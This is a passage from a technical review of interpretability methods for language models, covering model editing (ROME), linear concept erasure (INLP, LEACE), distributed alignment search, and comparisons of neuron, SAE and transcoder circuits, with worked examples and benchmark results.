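Defenders of tracing can reply that it identified the right kind of place to edit, the MLPs at the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average at that token than at others, and when Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers instead, the models mostly just repeated the new answer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing was useful in this way, though they note that a fact-by-fact test of token positions would be stronger evidence. So far, tracing has helped researchers choose a token and a type of component, but not a layer for a particular fact.

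Other ways of locating facts may do better. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the MLPs that add a fact to the model's representation of the subject. For athletes, these were the layers where a classifier became much better at reading the person's sport from the representation. Edits made by fine-tuning only these layers held up better on multiple-choice questions, and the old answers were harder to bring back by retraining on half of the edited facts. Edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Knowing where a model looks up a fact can therefore help with editing, but the benefit appeared in demanding tests and with edits far larger than rank one.

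### Storage or leverage

An edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. W turns 6,400 neuron activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 dimensions of neuron activity never reach the residual stream. A rank-one edit can connect that unused activity to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL had almost the same effect as an activation edit along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that W normally discards, the activation edit had virtually no effect. The combined direction described in the background section uses the same kind of normally inactive route. They point out that this isn't a flaw in an edit, which is supposed to change the model, but it does mean that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

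*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that a well-optimised edit can work even on randomly chosen attention heads. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen because classifiers could detect truthfulness from them. With the original editing method, those heads worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead optimised a rank-one edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Classifiers could not easily detect truthfulness from any of those five heads. The strength of an edit could depend on every head in the same layer, so even the single-head edits were not fully confined to one head.

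A successful small weight edit is thus mainly evidence of how powerful the editing method is. ROME raised the new answer's probability almost as much when it edited layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, so its success at one layer is very weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

The edits do provide some evidence about how the model represents the *subject*. The value v* is whatever vector produces the desired output, but the key comes from the model's own activity. An edit can carry over to new contexts and leave similar subjects unchanged only if that activity is similar each time the model reads the subject's name and different for other names. In tests by He and colleagues, edits to the first step of a question usually carried over to a reworded prompt at layer 5, but did so only 31.7% of the time at layer 20. They suspect that keys in later layers depend more on the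 wording. High paraphrase and neighbourhood scores therefore suggest that the edited layer identifies the subject consistently. The rank doesn't provide this evidence, because it would be 1 even if the edit failed on every paraphrase.

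## Concept erasure and freely chosen directions

A ROME edit can move a layer's output in any direction. Concept erasure also lets researchers choose any direction, but they use it to remove a concept, such as gender or part of speech, from a model's activations while changing everything else as little as possible. Researchers use erasure to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender, or to find out whether a model needs a concept. The unit count is the number of directions the edit removes.

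### Guarding a label against linear predictors

Erasure is always relative to a class of predictors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call a label *guarded* if no classifier in the chosen class can predict it from the vectors more accurately than always guessing its most common value. If the class contains every linear classifier (one that scores a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates), the label is *linearly guarded*.

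Their method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). They train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the label, then remove its direction from every vector:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w)w

Since w·x′ is always zero, this classifier no longer works. A new one may still predict the label from what remains, so the method repeats the training and removal until no classifier beats guessing. Each round removes one direction for a two-valued label and up to one per class otherwise.

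"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested INLP on GloVe, a collection of fixed vectors for English words, after labelling words as leaning male, female or neither. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. The paper concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

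That number turned out to reflect the method more than the vectors. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fixed the number of directions in advance and set up a contest between a projection P that removes them and a classifier θ:

minimise over θ, maximise over P: the loss of θ when it predicts the label from Px

Their algorithm, R-LACE, solves an easier version in which P may also be a blend of projections. Removing one direction from GloVe lowered accuracy to almost 50%, while accuracy was still higher after INLP had removed 20. They also reduced BERT's vectors for short biographies to 300 dimensions, erased gender from them, and checked whether a classifier could still predict each person's profession.

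| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. One well-chosen direction was therefore as effective as a hundred and did much less damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for an even simpler method, which removes only the difference between the two classes' average vectors. This method hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

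### The covariance condition

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly what a linear eraser has to remove. Write the label as a list of k numbers, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The *covariance* between the activation x and entry j of the label, which measures how they vary together, is

cov(x, zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)

where pⱼ is the share of examples in class j, μⱼ is the average activation in that class and μ is the overall average. Belrose and colleagues proved that a label is linearly guarded exactly when all these covariances are zero, which means that every class has the same average activation.

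Half of the proof is short. For a convex loss, such as squared error, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than the best predictor that ignores its input.

This definition concerns loss, whereas the 2020 definition concerned accuracy, and data can satisfy the first but not the second. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, which satisfies the loss definition, but a threshold at zero still sorts four of the six values correctly.

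An edit of the form Px + b changes each covariance to P cov(x, zⱼ), so it erases the concept exactly when P sends all the covariance vectors to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, by average squared distance. For two classes, let d = μ₁ − μ₀ and let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, which for simplicity has an inverse. The eraser is then

r(x) = x − s(x)d, where s(x) = (C⁻¹d)ᵀ(x − μ) / (C⁻¹d)ᵀd

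The fraction has the same form as the factor that determines how strongly a ROME edit affects other subjects.

### A worked example with four points

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the method with four equally likely activations. In the table below, the third column shows the result of removing the second coordinate entirely, and the last shows the result of one round of INLP with a least-squares predictor.

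| Activation | Label | Second coordinate removed | LEACE | One round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2), and the overall average is zero. The matrix C has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). This gives C⁻¹d = (−2, 2) and

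s(x) = (2x₂ − 2x₁)/4 = (x₂ − x₁)/2

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (0, x₂ − x₁) = (x₁, x₁)

After the LEACE edit, each remaining point occurs equally often with both labels, so the points no longer carry any information about the label. Removing the second coordinate also achieves this, but it moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the label.

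INLP starts from the best predictor, x₂ − x₁, and removes the direction (−1, 1). The class averages become (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the label can still be partly predicted. A second round removes the only remaining direction and reduces every point to zero. INLP therefore removes two directions when it only needs to remove one, d. This happens because the direction that best predicts a label is generally C⁻¹d rather than d.

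### Why the minimum count cannot rank representations

The *rank* of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them. An eraser must send every covariance vector to zero, so it must remove at least as many directions as their rank, and LEACE removes exactly that many. The class averages, weighted by class size, average to μ, so the k covariance vectors add up to zero and at most k − 1 of them are independent. A two-valued concept needs one direction, or none if the class averages are already equal. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

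Now suppose a researcher describes the same activations in new coordinates, y = Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. Then

cov(y, zⱼ) = A cov(x, zⱼ)

An invertible matrix keeps independent vectors independent, so the rank doesn't change. The minimum count is therefore the same for neurons, rotated neurons and any other representation related to them by an invertible linear map. The best edit is also the same, because LEACE minimises the squared distance under every weighting of the directions at once. If researchers can remove any direction, they cannot use the minimum count to tell which of these representations is better.

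The count does depend on the representation if the set of units is fixed. Suppose researchers may only set whole coordinates to a constant. Each such change removes only that coordinate's covariance with the label, so they must change every coordinate that covaries with it. In the four-point example, only x₂ covaries with the label, so the count is 1. In the coordinates (x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁), the points become (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). Both coordinates now covary with the label, so the count is 2. If researchers can choose any direction, the count is 1 in both coordinate systems.

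For two-valued concepts, the problem extends beyond linear changes of coordinates. An SAE's latent strengths are a nonlinear function of the activation, but erasing one freely chosen direction in the space of these strengths is again enough to guard the label linearly, so a poor dictionary would get the same count as an excellent one. The count can differ between dictionaries when a concept is erased by ablating individual latents, because the choice is then limited to the latents in each dictionary.

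### Removing information and changing behaviour

As Antverg and Belinkov found with neurons, a model may not use the information its activations encode. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by using INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available. The fourth column adds the maximum number of directions LEACE would need to remove, which is the number of classes minus one.

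| Property | Classes | Directions INLP removed | Most LEACE could need | Word accuracy after INLP | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 40 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 44 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 11 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 19 | 133 | 18 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 1 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
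| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 1 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, classifier accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure.

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because INLP left only 30 of the 768 directions. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

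Erasing a concept by removing fewer directions can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test in BERT, one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. They attribute the difference to the hundreds of extra directions that INLP removes. Removing fewer directions is useful here because it leaves fewer other explanations for a change in behaviour.

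Two erasure methods can remove the same number of directions and have very different effects on a model. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 both without an edit and after they removed random directions. LEACE raised it to 1.73. SAL, an older method that removes as many directions as LEACE but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. A researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

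### What nonlinear predictors can still recover

Nonlinear classifiers can often still read a concept after linear erasure. A small neural network recovered gender from GloVe with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90% after R-LACE. A label can be fully readable even when linear erasure has no directions to remove. If one class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes have mean (0, 0), but the product x₁x₂ is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

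This matters for behaviour because a model's later layers are nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained new linear classifiers to predict it from the layers after that one. The classifiers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the erasure. If an erasure does not change the output, the output may not depend on the concept, or later layers may have recovered it.

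Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop all nonlinear predictors from recovering a label without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) takes a more limited approach, learning a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar, as well as their averages. Researchers choose how many directions to remove, balancing erasure against preserving other information. The paper reports no generally best number, so there is no clear minimum as there is in the linear case.

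*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE with SPLINCE, another linear erasure method, which must also preserve the activations' covariance with a second label, such as profession. If each label has two values, removing one direction can still erase the first label and preserve the covariance with the second, unless the two labels' covariance vectors are parallel. The extra condition limits one kind of side effect and changes the edit, but it usually doesn't change the number of directions removed.

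*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of a task. Gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but predictable among nurses, a problem that Ravfogel and colleagues raised in 2020. A single linear edit that erases gender within every profession must remove the difference between men's and women's average activations in each one. These differences can point in as many directions as there are professions. For the same activations, the minimum number of directions to remove is therefore 1 for erasure over the whole dataset and possibly dozens for erasure within each profession.

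### Learning a direction for a causal variable

Erasure starts from labels. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the steps a network takes, and looks for directions that carry the result of a particular step. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two neurons,

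h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores p and q separately and then combines them. If so, taking p from a run on (1, 1) and patching it into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true".

The neurons (h₁, h₂) have values (−0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.60, 1.28) in the other. Copying only h₁ into the base run gives a sum of 1.54, and copying only h₂ gives 0.94, so neither changes the answer. Copying both changes it, but also copies q. If the base input were (0, 0), the network would then answer "true", which is wrong because only p should have changed. No set of neurons works for every pair of inputs, but p is the activation's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and patching that one direction gives the right answer for every pair.

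In general, DAS patches a subspace of a chosen number of dimensions:

x′ = x + Q(x_source − x)

where Q projects onto the subspace. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the subspace, so that the patched network's outputs match those of the hypothesised algorithm. The share of patches that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers using DAS have to try different numbers of dimensions by hand, while a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number during the search. DAS has since become a strong method for locating causal variables, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, rank it above the unsupervised alternatives they tested.

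Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesised one variable for each pair, representing whether its objects are equal. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Alignments with actual neurons reached at most 73%. The number of dimensions needed per variable is 1, 2 or 8, depending on the accuracy required, and at eight the two subspaces fill the whole layer.

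A perfect score can also come from the wrong variable. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "taxi" implying "car". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words there, so patching the subspace could transfer the relation between them even though the network had not yet computed it.

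### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation before patching it. One could instead use any reversible map, including a highly nonlinear one, and treat the coordinates it produces as the units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, researchers can align a network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

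1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can recover whatever value the algorithm would compute from that input. The third means that the map can always return some activation that produces the required output. Together they let the map act as a huge lookup table. The assumptions are mild for language models, though Sutter and colleagues note that some models may be unable to produce every output.

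Their experiments went further than the theorem by also aligning networks that could not do the task. They aligned Pythia models of four sizes with a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. The algorithm's only internal variable is the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was 100% even in untrained models with random weights. A successful patch in these coordinates therefore shows nothing about how a model solves the task, since patches also succeed in models that cannot solve it.

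The maps had low accuracy when the test prompts used names that were absent from training. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a map that works by memorising its training inputs may not work on others. Testing on new names would therefore have shown that these alignments generalise poorly.

### Does a restriction to simple maps help?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS originally did. A linear map can fail to align with the model, so its success is informative. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a deep nonlinear map scored close to 100% throughout training, while the linear map's accuracy rose as the model got better at the task and was nearly perfect only at the end.

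However, it is not fully reliable. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues also found that DAS could raise accuracy in untrained networks if their hidden layers were far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. The misleading combined direction from the background section is itself linear.

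Linear maps may also miss variables that a model stores in some other way. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a competition to locate causal variables. The organisers scored entries on private test data, which for the indirect object task contained new names, so memorising the training names would not have been enough. Allowing somewhat more complex maps is thus reasonable, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh extra accuracy against extra complexity.

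Even if linear maps were always right, restricting the search to them would not make the count a way to rank representations. DAS can undo any rotation of the neurons, so it will find an equally small subspace with or without one. If the search allows every invertible linear map, the same holds for every linear change of coordinates. The restriction to linear maps does make it possible to compare layers, models or hypotheses. In Geiger and colleagues' equality network, for instance, the two variables were easy to patch in the first layer, but in the third, accuracy stayed near chance at every subspace size they tried.

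How freely the components were chosen also matters. Choosing one of 768 neurons allows only 768 options, while choosing one direction in the same space means setting 767 continuous numbers, and choosing a 64-dimensional subspace means setting 45,056. A single neuron that works on new prompts is therefore more surprising, and better evidence for the neuron basis, than a single trained direction is for any basis. The same caution applies to the supervised dictionary of Makelov and colleagues, even though its set of directions looks fixed. They computed each direction from the labels they later edited, so the dictionary's low count gives no independent evidence that the model uses those directions as its units.

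## Neurons compared with learned features

Researchers can distinguish representations by counting units only if they cannot tailor the units to the edit. Neurons and the latents of a trained SAE both meet this condition. Most direct comparisons between the two are based on the number of units in a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a task.

### Units kept and units edited

To find a circuit, researchers give every unit an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much it affects the model's answer. They keep the k units with the highest scores and ablate all the others, usually by setting each to its average value. If the model still performs the task, those k units are enough.

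Let m(M) be the whole model's performance, such as its average logit difference. Let m(C) be the performance with only the circuit C left, m(M∖C) the performance with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the performance with every unit ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because ablating everything relevant should leave no performance. Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4 with only the circuit left and 1.5 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and completeness is (1.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.125.

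The number of units a circuit keeps can differ greatly from the number an edit has to change. If a signal passes through three units in a row, a circuit needs all three, but an edit can change the answer at any one of them. If two units each carry the whole signal, a faithful circuit needs only one, but an edit that breaks the answer has to change both. Completeness is closer to an edit count, since it measures the effect of ablating the circuit's units. But ablation only removes a behaviour, whereas most of the edits in earlier sections are meant to produce a particular new one.

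Circuit size also depends on which text researchers average over. If they use the task's own prompts, a unit with the same value on every prompt keeps that value after ablation, so they can leave it out of the circuit even if the task depends on it. Averaging over general text would reveal the dependence and make the circuit larger.

### An early advantage for latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared circuits made of SAE latents with circuits made of neurons. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In harder versions, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

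They paired each prompt with one whose subject had the other number, and scored each unit by the estimated effect of patching in its value from the paired prompt:

effect ≈ average gradient × (value on the paired prompt − value on this prompt)

The average covers ten points between the two values. This is a form of integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.

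In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes in the latent circuits explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, it took about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons, respectively. The completeness results were similar. Ablating a few nodes from a latent circuit eliminated the model's performance, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

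These counts make the latents look somewhat more economical than they are, because some nodes in their circuits were whole error vectors. Both sets of counts also cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because units in the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the training sentences. Most importantly, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector, including coordinates of an MLP's output and of the residual stream, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary.

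### Neurons inside the MLP

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to choose units and 40 others to test them. Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP, before its output matrix, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output.

The likely reason is that each neuron inside the MLP affects almost every output coordinate, so keeping one neuron's effect can mean keeping thousands of coordinates. Having more units to choose from is a less likely explanation, because each of the model's MLPs has only 3.5 times as many inner neurons (14,336) as output coordinates (4,096).

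SAE latents still had slightly smaller circuits, but a better attribution method closed this gap. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which simplifies the gradient much as the robust gradient of Ernst and colleagues does. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped latents less. It slightly improved results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and didn't improve them for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

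The latents' large advantage in the earlier study therefore seems to have come mostly from where the researchers read the neurons and how they ranked them. But the figures of 200 and 50,000 are not directly comparable, because Arora and colleagues tested one kind of unit at a time and let the rest of the model run normally, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues covered attention, MLPs and the residual stream together. The fair comparison is within Arora and colleagues' own tests, where neurons and latents were about equally economical.

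A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 high-scoring neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

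### Learned features that match neurons

If neurons and learned features are equally economical, this may be because many of them are the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) investigated this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* using *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a few latents at a time to predict an MLP's output from its input, rather than to rebuild an activation.

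A *neuron feature* is a latent that reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron, with a neuron's positive and negative values treated as two separate units. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were common in the later layers. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all latent activations for the smallest model, and 37.1% and 82.8% for the largest. The two representations therefore often describe the model's activity in those layers with the same units, so their counts should often be similar.

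The other latents were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for latents that appeared in both. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 did, close to the 20,480 units produced by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. About half of these shared latents were neuron features, and the share was higher in transcoders with fewer latents.

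They also replaced the MLPs with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. These models matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. This may overstate the neurons' advantage, because the linear map's training rewarded matching predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match MLP outputs. In another test, which measured how much of the influence on an answer passes through the chosen units, one family of transcoders beat neurons at practical circuit sizes.

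Learned features can still represent a concept with fewer units than neurons can when the concept has no neuron of its own. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, while the transcoder had latents specific to red that each combined two to four neurons. The difference was larger for two-word phrases, where the best latent for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost no cases for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these concepts as single units.

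Transcoders can also make a computation look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write directly to several later layers. In a small logical network with a known algorithm, these transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that matched the output but omitted the intermediate steps.

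### Scoring circuits of every size

The comparisons so far depend on the faithfulness a researcher demands, as any unit count depends on its threshold. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing one threshold in their MIB benchmark, which measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the connections, the two scores are

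CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits of every size perform exactly as well as the full model.

CPR (average faithfulness) and CMD (the average distance of faithfulness from 1) favour different circuits, because faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. For the indirect object task in Gemma-2-2B, one leading method scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD. Different circuits must have produced the two scores, since an average faithfulness of 3.2 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.2.

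Circuits can consist of whole attention heads, single neurons or connections, so the benchmark needs a common measure of size. It counts the connections that leave each component, weighted by the share of the component's neurons that the circuit keeps:

size = sum over connections of (neurons kept in the source / all neurons in the source)

If a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing connections, keeping 192 of its neurons adds 25 to the circuit's size. Under this rule, circuits built by selecting individual connections did much better than circuits built by selecting nodes. With one common attribution method, the CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 0.03 for connections and 0.38 for nodes, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues think nodes do badly because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing connections. The ranking therefore depends partly on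 how the benchmark counts each unit toward a circuit's size.

The areas are also insensitive to differences between very small circuits. If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 at some size k₀, CMD would equal k₀. Making the circuit 100 times smaller, from 1% of the model to 0.01%, would then improve the score by less than 0.01. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing search methods than for measuring the kind of difference Marks and colleagues reported.

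Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always produce the best circuits. On identifying indirect objects in a small Qwen model, exact patching had a circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for an approximate method. The researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that the effects of changing connections individually may not predict the effect of changing many together.

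In late 2025, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in a shared task based on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report gains from averaging the scores of several attribution methods and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the best combined method reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline. No method was best on both scores.

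### Finding a chosen variable

The benchmark's other part tests whether a representation isolates a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the earlier tests of distributed alignment search (DAS). Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with neurons, SAE latents and principal components, and trained a mask to select the units for each of these three alternatives.

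The table shows this accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers, for three variables in Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows are shared-task entries, both of which added nonlinear steps to DAS during training.

| Units patched | City's continent | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
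| SAE latents | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 46 | 35 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | no entry | 53 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 | 81 | no entry |

Supervised DAS directions scored higher than both SAE latents and neurons, and the SAE latents did no better than the neurons. This is a poor result for the SAEs, because these neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, where neurons should be at a disadvantage. However, the result does not settle which representation is more economical, because the mask could select any number of units. The scores measure how well a representation isolates a variable, not how few units this takes.

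In the shared task, the simple function worked about as well as the small network, so the improvement did not require a very flexible map. Arad and colleagues still want further checks that these methods find variables the model uses.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to need fewer units, rather than look for a better description of an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had only a few connections.

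They trained the models on Python code and used circuit size to judge each model as a whole. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they learned which nodes to keep. A node could be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a read from or write to one coordinate of the residual stream. They set every other node to its average over the training text and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. A model's score was the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

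Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, a second distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied the quote type to the end of the string.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making models larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. The researchers do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models.

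The researchers also describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability", and they tested one circuit by using it to predict a new error. In this circuit, the model estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did similarly capable dense models. This correct prediction is better evidence than the circuit's small size that the circuit describes the computation.

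Later results on these models are mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues, presents evidence that the small circuits do not match the model's computation.

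Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with maps, called *bridges*, that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed one channel that distinguished the two kinds of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. Each edit has a unit count of 1 in the sparse model, but the bridge can spread it over many coordinates of the dense model.

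### The cost of a large dictionary

A unit count treats every unit as equally cheap, however many there were to choose from. Picking one latent from a dictionary of 16,777,216 is a choice among 2²⁴ options, so it takes 24 bits to record. Picking three of 512 neurons is a choice among

(512 × 511 × 510) / 6 = 22,238,720

options, which takes about 24.4 bits. The counts are 1 and 3, but specifying which units to change takes almost the same amount of information.

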